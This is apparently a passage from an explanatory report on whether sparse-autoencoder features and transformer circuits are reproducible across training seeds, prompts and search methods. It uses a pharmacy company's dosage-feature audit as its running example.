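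An SAE also assumes that each feature is a single direction, but some concepts might need a plane. For instance, a model could represent the time of day as a point on a circle. Twelve evenly spaced atoms would approximate the circle, but so would the same twelve atoms turned by 10 degrees. If all times are equally common, both sets have the same error and the same penalty, so the random starting weights could determine which set the SAE learns.

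The plane may be identifiable even when the directions within it are not. An auditor could then measure how much of an activation lies in the plane, which doesn't depend on the choice of axes. This also helps with absorption. The atoms e₁ and e₂ span the same plane as e₁ and d, so a log triggered by any activity in that plane would include the dosage questions that a log triggered by e₁ alone would miss.

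## Features across repeated training runs

The uniqueness theorems depend on conditions that are hard to check in a real language model, but the pharmacy company can test its dosage feature more directly by training the SAE again. It keeps the language model and the training text the same and changes only the seed for the SAE's starting weights. If the new SAE also has a dosage feature, the first one was probably not an accident of the starting weights. This tests only the SAE, so it doesn't show whether the language model would represent dosage the same way if its developers retrained it.

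### Two dictionaries from the same activations

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on Pythia-160M, each with about 32,000 features, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines how strongly it responds to an activation, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. They matched the two dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. They called a feature shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of features were shared, and for SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

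With nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in an average SAE had no partner in any of the other eight. If every feature had a 42% chance of appearing in any other run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013), so some features must return far more often than others.

Some features without a close match in the other SAE were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 when a language model used it to predict which texts would activate the feature. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. An auditor who searches one SAE for a deception feature and finds none therefore can't conclude that the model has none, because an SAE trained with another seed might have contained one.

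### How often a feature returns

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature i in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. If Xᵢ is that count, the estimated reappearance probability is

p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / 95.

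The mean was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it returns in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it returns in at most 5%. In their tables for this setting, 45% to 52% of features are stable and 8% to 10% are unstable. Around 40% of features therefore belong to neither group, although they describe the groups as clearly separated. The unstable share also varies by layer. In GPT-2, it was 22% in layer 4 and 3% in layer 10.

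They then removed features from the SAE's reconstruction to see which ones mattered. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so they removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features eliminated about 1.6 times as many activations as removing the stable ones, yet did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-word predictions.

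Among features with good explanations, the explanation included the word "substring" for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones. A typical unstable feature responds to words beginning with "Tor", and a typical stable one to the phrase "no longer". A feature that tracks the meaning of dosage questions is therefore more likely to be stable than one that matches part of a word. But a feature can matter to an auditor even if it has little effect on average predictions. A feature for newborns' doses, for example, would rarely be active and so would barely change the average.

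### Why 30% and 75% are not comparable

The mean reappearance probability is also the expected share of features found in a single other run, so the two headline figures measure the same kind of thing. The main difficulty in comparing them is that their matching rules differ. Gerasimov and colleagues look only at decoder directions, while Paulo and Belrose also require the encoders to agree.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) shows how much the matching rule can affect the result. In one of its experiments on images of handwritten digits, 48% of features had a close decoder direction in another run, but fewer than 2% passed the stricter rule. The language-model experiments also used different models, different parts of the network and very different dictionary sizes. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries,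 so a low figure for 131,000 features does not show that Llama's features are inherently harder to recover than GPT-2's.

Similar directions don't guarantee similar behaviour either. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) proved that two features can have identical decoder directions and never be active on the same input. For example, an "adult doses" feature in one SAE and a "children's doses" feature in another could both add the same dosage direction. Their decoder similarity would be 1, but a log that records only inputs activating one feature would miss every input that activates the other.

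*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) compares the effects of matched features in image-processing networks. Li removed a feature, separately removed its match in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained with a different seed, and compared the two changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the network, layer and dictionary size. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random decoder directions.

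The same error, measured at the layer where Li removed the feature, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ.

Here c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the two features' activations across all tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even if the two features' activations are proportional across all tokens (ρ = 1), the error can't fall below 1 − c². At the usual threshold of c = 0.7, the error is at least 0.51, about twice Li's limit. This layer-level error predicted the result of the output test for about 99% of pairs, so two features that barely count as "the same" under the usual rule will rarely have interchangeable effects.

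### A subspace that returns

Some features may be unstable because SAEs can divide the same space in different ways, for example by rotating a set of directions within a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial example with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but recovered the features in the plane only about a quarter of the time. The space they learned for those 20 features was still more similar across seeds than chance would predict.

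Gerasimov and colleagues found a comparable pattern in GPT-2. They calculated which directions best summarised the unstable features of one SAE. The same directions also summarised the unstable features of other SAEs well, so SAEs trained from different seeds seem to differ partly in how they divide a shared region. They caution that this may not explain every unstable feature.

The region is also too large for the pharmacy company to monitor. Its effective dimension, which gives less weight to minor directions, is 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500. A log triggered by any activity there would probably store almost everything. The company would need a much smaller subspace, such as the plane spanned by two dosage-related features, and would have to check that this plane reappears across training runs.

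An overall measurement can also be more stable than the underlying features. *PhysSAE* (2026) examines networks trained to solve differential equations. Matched features from different SAE seeds had a mean similarity of only about 0.35, but the measured localisation of causal effects stayed stable when the researchers retrained the networks themselves.

### Whether more data helps

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. For one SAE type on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that passed Paulo and Belrose's strict rule was 2.2% at 5 million tokens, 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million. Reconstruction at 5 million tokens was already close to that of the 500-million-token SAE. A company that stops training when reconstruction levels off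 may therefore stop too early to get reproducible features.

These figures don't measure how well two runs with different seeds agree when both are trained on the same amount of data. The runs may also have shared a seed. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were independent. If the runs did share their starting weights, runs with independent seeds would probably agree less than these did.

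Gerasimov and colleagues ran the more direct test, training separately seeded SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell at first as the amount of data increased, then levelled off at about 8%. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data eventually learn the same features, but they have to assume that the best dictionary is unique and that training finds it, neither of which more data can guarantee.

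### Making the runs agree

The type of SAE strongly affects stability. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2. The ReLU type penalises the sum of the feature strengths, JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several numbers of active features.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
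|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, the SAE types that reconstruct activations best have the least stable features. Paulo and Belrose also found more feature overlap between seeds for ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs.

Another approach is to put the features in a fixed order. Wang, Quach and colleagues trained SAEs with the dictionary repeatedly cut off at varying lengths, so the early features have to reconstruct as much as possible without the later ones. In a simulation with 100 known features, this raised the average similarity between seeds from 0.57 to 0.66, and the similarity to the true features from 0.48 to 0.81. On Gemma-2-2B, the early features agreed better across seeds than those of SAEs that order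 their features only in groups, but the average agreement over all 4,096 features was lower. An ordered SAE may therefore help the company if its dosage feature comes early, and hurt if it comes late.

Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. Among features that survived training, the share that passed the strict rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in one setting only 1,699 of 16,384 features survived, so the number of shared features rose only from at most about 330 to about 600. They suspect that a smaller dictionary without the penalty would give similar results.

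Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs. They removed near-duplicates, built a new dictionary from the 16,384 features that recurred most often, and trained it briefly on about 2 million tokens. The new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had a slightly higher average explanation score (0.85 versus 0.82), but it did somewhat worse on two tests that remove concepts from the model. The extra training made some features less reproducible again, which suggests that unstable directions are useful for reconstruction. Pooling also discards rare features that appear in only one or two runs, and the dosage feature could be one of them.

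### When every run agrees on the wrong features

Agreement between runs is easy to produce artificially. If every run used the same fixed, random decoder directions, every feature would match across runs with a similarity of 1, even though training had not influenced them. Ordered SAEs show a milder version of this. When Wang, Quach and colleagues trained two with the same seed but different text, the average similarity was 0.8. They suspect that the later features had barely moved from their shared starting values.

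The usual quality scores may not reveal the problem, because SAEs whose directions stay close to random can score almost as well as fully trained ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with the decoder completely frozen at random directions. In one setting, these SAEs identified a concept from a single feature with an accuracy of 0.70, matching fully trained SAEs.

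A sparsity penalty can also lead every run to the same misleading feature, such as the "medical question" feature in the earlier example of absorption. That feature could have a reappearance rate of 100%, and a log based on it would still miss every dosage question. ReLU SAEs, which use such a penalty, had the most stable features on GPT-2, but this stability can't prove that the features are right. In the simulation by Song and colleagues, standard SAEs recovered the true directions little better than chance, though that doesn't prove that the GPT-2 features are wrong.

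Runs can also agree because they all miss the same features. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four SAE types they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Reappearance rates cannot reveal a rare feature that is missing from every dictionary.

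### Random networks as a control

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so an SAE trained on its activations shows what the SAE and the text can produce on their own. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings, especially with larger models, the explanation scores were close to those for trained networks. The features from the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found a small similarity between SAE features from randomised and trained language models. Such simple features could explain that similarity.

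Reappearance did better on this test. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, although explanations could still score highly. If the TopK method made runs agree regardless of the network, the random GPT-2 should also have had many stable features, so the trained model's stable features reflect something it learned. Absorption could still affect them, so the company also needs to test its feature on labelled dosage questions. If it uses an ordered or pooled SAE, it should repeat the random-network control with that method.

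### What the company can tell its auditor

The company doesn't need a reappearance rate if it saves one SAE and uses it only as a detector. It can say that feature 4,012 in the saved SAE is active on 96% of a fresh set of dosage questions, and the auditor can check this. Reproducibility matters once the company claims that the model itself has a dosage feature, because that claim shouldn't depend on the SAE's seed.

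To support that claim, the company should show that the feature reappears in nearly every run, that the matched features flag the same conversations, and that removing them has similar effects. If it has tested only one type of SAE, it should say so. If the individual features change between runs but a small subspace reappears, the company should describe the subspace and log any activity in it, without claiming that any single direction represents dosage.

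The reappearance rate should come with the number of runs. A feature with a true rate of only 55% would return in five out of five runs about 5% of the time. By the same standard, 19 returns in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 78%, and the company would need 59 returns in 59 runs to rule out anything below 95%. An average for the whole dictionary can't replace the rate for an individual feature. Song and colleagues reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched TopK features on language-model activations, but a dictionary with that average could still contain a dosage feature that never returns.

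A useful report might read: "The dosage feature returned in 19 of 20 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features, each trained on 1 billion tokens. We counted features as matching if their decoder similarity was at least 0.7. Each of the 19 matched features flagged between 91% and 96% of 500 new dosage questions." The auditor would also need the result for the twentieth SAE. If its other features flag the same questions, the SAE has kept the information but divided it into features differently. If none of them do, the SAE has lost the information, and the company should find out why before relying on the other 19.

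## Circuits: how many different ones explain the same behaviour

An auditor may want to know how the pharmacy company's model works out a dose, as well as which questions ask for one. The company could answer that a circuit of 60 connections determines whether the dose is for a child or an adult. The auditor could then examine those 60 connections instead of tens of thousands. But the circuit would be a poor basis for an audit if a different set of 60 connections would have passed the same tests.

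### How researchers find a circuit

Researchers first choose a narrow behaviour and write prompts that call for it. The most studied example is indirect object identification (IOI), where the model should complete "Anna and Tom sat down to dinner, and Tom passed the salt to" with "Anna". Each prompt has a corrupted version that lacks the clue or points to another answer.

Next they draw the model as a graph. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, the nodes are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and feedforward blocks, which process each token separately. Every node adds its output to a running total that later nodes take as input, so an edge runs from each node to the nodes after it. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges.

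To measure one edge e, the analyst runs the model on a clean prompt x and on its corrupted twin x′, and saves the activations. A third run uses x again but replaces whatever passes along e with its value from the corrupted run. This is called activation patching. If Y is the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, the effect of the edge is

S(e) = Y(x, with e taken from x′) − Y(x).

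Suppose the company's model scores "half a tablet" 3.0 higher than "one tablet" when the patient is a child, and patching an edge lowers the difference to 1.8. The effect of that edge is −1.2.

Patching every edge on hundreds of prompts is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each change in activation by the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change at that point would change Y. The analyst then keeps the edges with the largest scores. A slower method, ACDC, checks the edges one by one and deletes any whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold.

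The last step tests faithfulness. The analyst runs the model with only the circuit's edges intact and measures the circuit error, which is the share of answers that differ from the full model's. A second test removes the circuit and leaves the rest of the model intact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a component necessary if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active.

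More than one circuit can pass both tests. Joshi and colleagues point out that activation patching relies on assumptions researchers rarely state, such as that the chosen components account for every causal pathway and that patching does not activate a dormant parallel circuit. The original IOI study did not claim that its circuit was complete in this sense.

### Starting from an algorithm

Researchers can instead start with a candidate algorithm and look for it in the network. For example, XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is true. One algorithm for it computes P = "A or B" and Q = "A and B", then outputs "P and not Q".

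An interchange intervention tests whether a group of neurons holds Q. On the input (1, 1), Q is 1 and the output is 0. On the input (1, 0), Q is 0. If we run the algorithm on (1, 1) but take Q from (1, 0), the output becomes 1. If the neurons hold Q, copying their activations from the network's run on (1, 0) into its run on (1, 1) should also change the network's output to 1. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 ordered pairs to test. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the swap. A mapping from neurons to variables is perfect if this accuracy is 100% for every variable.

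### One small network, 45,702 explanations

Méloux and colleagues tried both routes on a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. Starting from circuits, they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543. Starting from algorithms, they tested two candidates and found 159 perfect mappings after discarding redundant ones. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so even the stricter causal test could not establish which one the network used.

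Another network from the same study shows why there are so many readings. One of its neurons has low activation if both inputs are 1, medium if one is, and high if neither is. An analyst will call the neuron "not both" if they set the cutoff between "off" and "on" below the medium level, and "neither" if they set it above. Both labels fit, and each leads to a different account of later neurons.

Other readings of that network differ only in situations that never arise. The output neuron receives signals from two neurons. In one reading it computes "not the first", and in another it computes "the second but not the first". These readings disagree only when both signals are 0, which no input produces. An interchange intervention could force that combination and rule out one of them. Stricter tests would shorten the list of 45,543, but the 159 mappings had already passed interchange tests.

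The median number of explanations also rose quickly as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first route and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first route. These medians exclude networks where the search found none. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit with exactly one reading. The circuit-first figures are lower limits, because the researchers skipped circuits that kept more than 70% of the network.

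### Do toy networks and loose criteria explain the result?

Networks with a dozen neurons are far smaller than language models. Larger networks have room for more alternative explanations, but they also perform more tasks, which may reduce the number. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size to compute between one and six logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly up to four gates and then levelled off. A language model performs an enormous number of tasks, so it may have fewer alternative explanations than its size suggests.

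*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* complicates this argument. On simpler tasks, similar small networks had a single causal pathway but increasingly redundant circuits, so a network with one pathway can still have many circuits. Wider hidden layers significantly increased the number of equivalent circuits, while training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly related to uniqueness.

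Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its first layers, with 784 inputs and 128 neurons each, were too large to search, so they searched only the last few layers and found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. The layers they searched were only three neurons wide, so the result shows that multiple valid circuits remain when a small network is part of a larger one, but it provides little evidence about wide layers.

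A second objection is that the criteria are too permissive. A circuit passes if it gives the right answers, even if nobody can explain why the parts outside it don't matter. In its full form, causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions, also requires an explanation to account for all the low-level states and justify whatever it leaves out. Méloux and colleagues think stricter criteria of this kind could help. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would, because one extra node is a weak reason to reject a completely different explanation, and in their experiments this preference still left more than one explanation.

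The pragmatic reply is that explanations are not unique and don't need to be. For example, physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. On this view, an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the model.

Whether this satisfies an auditor depends on what the company does with its circuit. If the company uses it to predict which prompts will produce a wrong dose, it can test those predictions, and a rival circuit that predicts equally well isn't a problem. If the company claims that the model can no longer recommend opioid doses because it disabled the circuit that recommends them, a rival circuit could still recommend them. The circuit's perfect score before the change can't rule this out, so the auditor would have to test the model after the change.

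### Circuits as estimates

Language models are too large to list all their circuits, so researchers repeat the search and compare the circuits they find. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat each search as an estimate from a sample. Each edge has a true average effect over all prompts of a given kind. The analyst estimates that effect from a few hundred prompts, then builds the circuit from the edges whose estimates pass a cut-off.

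In GPT-2 small, an edge's measured effect varies between prompts. The standard deviation was often about half the mean with exact patching, and often exceeded the mean with edge attribution patching (EAP). Suppose an analyst uses 100 prompts to decide which of two edges to include in a circuit, and their true average effects are 1.00 and 1.05. If the errors are independent and the standard deviation equals the mean, the analyst will pick the weaker edge about 36% of the time. If the standard deviation is half the mean, as it often was with exact patching, this falls to about 24%.

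They then repeated whole searches on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, for IOI and two other standard tasks. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

| What changed between searches | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Random resample of the same prompts | 0.56 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.79 | 30% |
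| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

An overlap of 0.56 between circuits of equal size means each shares 72% of its edges with the other. But circuits that disagree with the model on 44% of inputs explain it poorly, so much of this variation comes from bad estimates rather than equally good alternatives. Méloux and colleagues also distinguish this kind of instability, which more data or better methods might reduce, from non-identifiability.

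The analyst's settings can change which circuit is found even when the prompts stay the same. On a task about choosing a later year, two settings gave the instruction-tuned Llama model circuits with 28 and 10 edges. Both had a circuit error of about 20%, but they shared only three edges, calculated from the published overlap of 0.086. On IOI, two other settings gave circuits that shared one edge, but this is weaker evidence because at least one of the circuits was wrong on 69% of prompts.

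Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. The average overlap in their own experiments would not meet this threshold. As with SAE features, even strong agreement between runs would not rule out other circuits that explain the same behaviour.

### Searching for a second circuit on purpose

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched directly for alternative circuits. They gave every edge in GPT-2 an on/off switch and trained the switches to solve IOI with as few edges as possible, setting all other edges to zero. Then they trained a second set of switches with a penalty for using any edge in the first circuit.

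The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each picks the right name every time, but they share only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges. Removing either circuit from the full model lowers its accuracy to about 46%, roughly what guessing between two names would give. A removal test would therefore make each circuit look indispensable, although the other can do the task alone.

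The set of edges common to all such circuits kept shrinking as more circuits were included, up to 20. The researchers also found a circuit with just three edges. When they banned any one of these edges, the search still found other good circuits, so none of the three was essential.

These results rule out the claim that only one sparse part of GPT-2 can do IOI. They are less informative about what GPT-2 normally does. Training 32,500 switches on a task might assemble a route that the intact model never relies on, and showing that a circuit works in isolation can't exclude this. Chen and colleagues argue that the alternatives coexist in normal operation, unlike the backup heads that earlier researchers saw become active only after damage. The penalty on overlap also deliberately pushes their circuits to differ, so ordinary searches should find more similar circuits.

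### Many circuits, one mechanism

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* whether circuits that look different also work differently. In their copying task, the model reads five random words, a target word and ten distractors, then the same five words again, and has to produce the target. The rule is the same for rare and common words, but if the circuits for rare words look different, an analyst could easily conclude that the model has a separate mechanism for them.

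The team sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data and added a mixed control condition. They ran ACDC 75 times, once for each of three independent samples per condition in each of five Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits were good by the usual standards. In the four larger models, each circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy on its own band. In all five models, removing a circuit cut accuracy to 0.44% or less, and every circuit beat 100 random circuits of the same size.

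The circuits differed only slightly more between bands than between samples from the same band. The strict core in the table is the set of edges that appear in all five conditions.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Share of circuit accuracy kept by the strict core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 53% |
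| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 14% |

Makou and colleagues call the apparent difference phantom specialisation, because circuits from one band also worked on the others. In the largest model, circuits were 88% accurate on their own band and averaged 86% on the others. Only 21% to 27% of that model's edges recurred in all three searches within a band, but circuits performed about as well on another sample's test prompts as on their own.

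They also added each band's own edges to the strict core and measured the gain in accuracy. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 76 percentage points on the band that supplied the edges and by 73 on the others, so 97% of the gain carried over. This share was 81% in the smallest model and between 93% and 96% in the rest. Adding random edges raised accuracy by at most 3 points.

This test may be less demanding than it sounds. In every model, the gain equals the whole gap between the strict core and the complete circuit, yet the paper also reports that edges unique to one band add almost nothing once the widely shared ones are included. This could be because the researchers added every edge outside the core, including edges that several bands share, which would make high transfer less surprising. The tests of complete circuits don't have this problem.

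The averages hide one practical difference. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72% on rare words. The team attributes this to size, since the circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. That fits with a single mechanism, but a circuit that a company extracted from common drug names could still fail on rare ones.

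Makou and colleagues also copied the internal state at the final position from one prompt into another. The four larger models then produced the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. The swap usually worked best near the end of the network, where the state may already contain the answer. Two different mechanisms that store their answers in the same format would also pass this test, so it is weaker evidence than the circuit transfers.

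### Could the method have detected two mechanisms?

A method that always reports one mechanism would have produced the same result, so Makou and colleagues built a task with two. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cues. After one cue, the model has to copy a word from the prompt, and after the other it has to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads damaged only the copying and removing feedforward blocks damaged only the memorised answers, which confirmed that the models used different parts for the two rules.

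The same search method then separated the two rules in all six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 between samples, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.14 expected by chance for circuits of these sizes. Circuits transferred almost perfectly between samples, but the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

The control shows that the method can detect a sharp split, but it is less clear that it would detect a partial one in a large pretrained model. In a second experiment, on choosing "is" or "are" to match a noun, circuits again transferred broadly between frequency bands, and only one of the five models showed an advantage for a circuit's own band (1.9 percentage points). Circuits for rarer nouns were not consistently larger in this experiment, so that pattern seems specific to the copying task.

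Different circuits sometimes reflect different mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for variants of the same task and finds only 43 of 136 pairs in which each circuit also explained the model's behaviour on the other variant. In some IOI pairs, neither circuit did. Imprecise circuits may account for some of the failures, because the study used a refined form of EAP, which in Makou and colleagues' experiments kept at most 15% of the four larger models' accuracy at ACDC's circuit sizes. Still, a company can't assume that "What dose for a child?" and "Is 500 mg too much for a six-year-old?" use the same mechanism, so it needs to test each circuit on both kinds of question.

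### Which connections did the test keep?

The result of a transfer test depends on whether the test keeps connections individually or by their source, a detail often missing from published scores. Suppose a circuit includes one of the 200 connections leaving an attention head. An edge-level test keeps that connection and patches the other 199, while a source-level test keeps all 200 because the head belongs to the circuit.

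Makou and colleagues scored the strict core both ways. Source-level accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher. In the largest model, the core scored about 12% with only its own edges and about 97% with every connection that leaves its components. An auditor who saw only the second number would think the listed edges were nearly a complete explanation, when most of the accuracy depended on unlisted edges.

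Source-level testing is fine for a claim about components. If the company says "these 20 attention heads are enough", the test should keep all of those heads' connections. The resulting score doesn't support a claim about 60 particular edges.

### How far a shared core can be trusted

The strict core does badly in large models because it excludes an edge if even one search misses it by chance. Makou and colleagues got better results from the edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions. In the four larger models, these edges closed at least 99% of the gap between the strict core and the full circuit. This looser core also contained a recognisable mechanism. Some attention heads mark which word came before each word, and others, called induction heads, use these marks to find where the sequence appeared earlier and copy what followed.

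This seems to conflict with the 20 circuits for IOI, whose common part kept shrinking. The results differ because the researchers searched differently. Makou and colleagues ran one method repeatedly and kept what it usually chose, while Chen and colleagues penalised every edge that an earlier search had used. A shared core is therefore invariant across a particular collection of searches, so a company that reports one should say which searches it ran.

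*CIRCUS* (2026) builds an explicit collection of circuits by running 25 combinations of analysis settings. Only 625 edges, or 2.5%, appeared under all 25. These had about 70 times as much influence on average as edges that appeared under a single setting, but about 6,200 edges that depended on the settings still carried 45% of the total influence. The correlation between an edge's stability and the effect of removing it was only 0.29. An auditor can reasonably start with the stable edges, but an edge's instability is not a good reason to ignore it.

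*Certified Circuits* (2026) provides a guarantee for one source of variation, the choice of prompts. Its method repeats the circuit search on many random subsets of the prompts and classifies a component as in or out of the circuit only if that decision provably holds after any change of up to a fixed number of prompts. It leaves the remaining components unclassified. A different search method could still return a different circuit.

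Even a very stable core may have little to do with the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models. At the level of attention heads and feedforward blocks, about 89% of the circuit for a typical prompt belonged to its task's common set. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. If the company removed its "dosage circuit" and the model could no longer answer dosage questions, it would still have to check whether the model could do unrelated tasks, such as adding two numbers.

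Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but only about 4% of the neurons in a typical prompt's circuit belonged to the common set. The circuits also depended on the method used to find them. Component circuits that two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 overlap between circuits that one of these methods found for two different tasks.

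### When two circuits count as the same mechanism

If the edges can differ while the mechanism stays the same, researchers need another way to compare mechanisms. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose comparing interpretations by the families of networks that implement them. An interpretation is a high-level account of what a network does, such as "sort the numbers, then check that none is missing", and many different networks can implement it. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

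Nobody can list all those networks, so Sun and Toneva sample them. They alter components outside model 1's circuit, which should give a variant with the same mechanism, and do the same with model 2. They then check whether each model's activations are more similar to its own variant's than to the other model's. Two sets of activations are similar if a linear transformation can turn one into the other with little error. If the two models share a mechanism, each model's activations should be more similar to its own variant's about half the time.

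A score called congruity summarises the comparisons. Ten rounds give 20 comparisons, and congruity is 0 if the models' own variants win all 20, 0.5 if they win 15, and 1 if they win 10.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks with known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted duplicates. The researchers made 100 variants of each, with different architectures and weights. Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and was only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. High congruity can therefore indicate that quite different networks use the same algorithm.

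On the IOI task, earlier researchers had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models of several sizes. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, consistent with those findings. The families also differ in training data and design, so the low score between them may not be due entirely to their using different algorithms.

The theory explains what similar activations can and can't establish. Let d be the distance between two models' activations, s an allowance for differences in their outputs and for imperfect measurement, and L the largest factor by which a small change in a circuit can alter the activations. The distance between the two interpretations is then at least

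(d − s) / (L + 1).

With d = 1.0, s = 0.4 and L = 2, the interpretations are at least 0.2 apart, so they can't be equivalent. Showing that two interpretations are close is harder, because the upper limit on their distance also depends on how much the networks implementing each interpretation vary. An account like "the model reads the question and works out the dose" fits so many different networks that similar activations would barely support it.

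Sun and Toneva need a circuit to know which components they can safely alter, so their method also has a problem that comes from circuit discovery. If a second circuit runs through those components, altering them could change the mechanism that the variant was supposed to preserve. The company could still use congruity to compare its current model with the next one if it repeats the test with several circuits. The experiments on language models compare different sizes and families, so they don't show how high the score would be for two models that differ only in their training seed.

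### Circuit statements that stay true

The most secure statement a company can make is about the effect of a fully described intervention, such as "On these 500 prompts, replacing the activity on these 60 edges with values from the corrupted prompts lowers accuracy from 94% to 8%." Anyone with the same model and prompts can repeat this and should get the same result. The statement stays true even if someone finds another circuit, because it doesn't depend on the 60 edges being the only ones that matter. For prompts outside the 500, the company can give the average effect with a margin of error.

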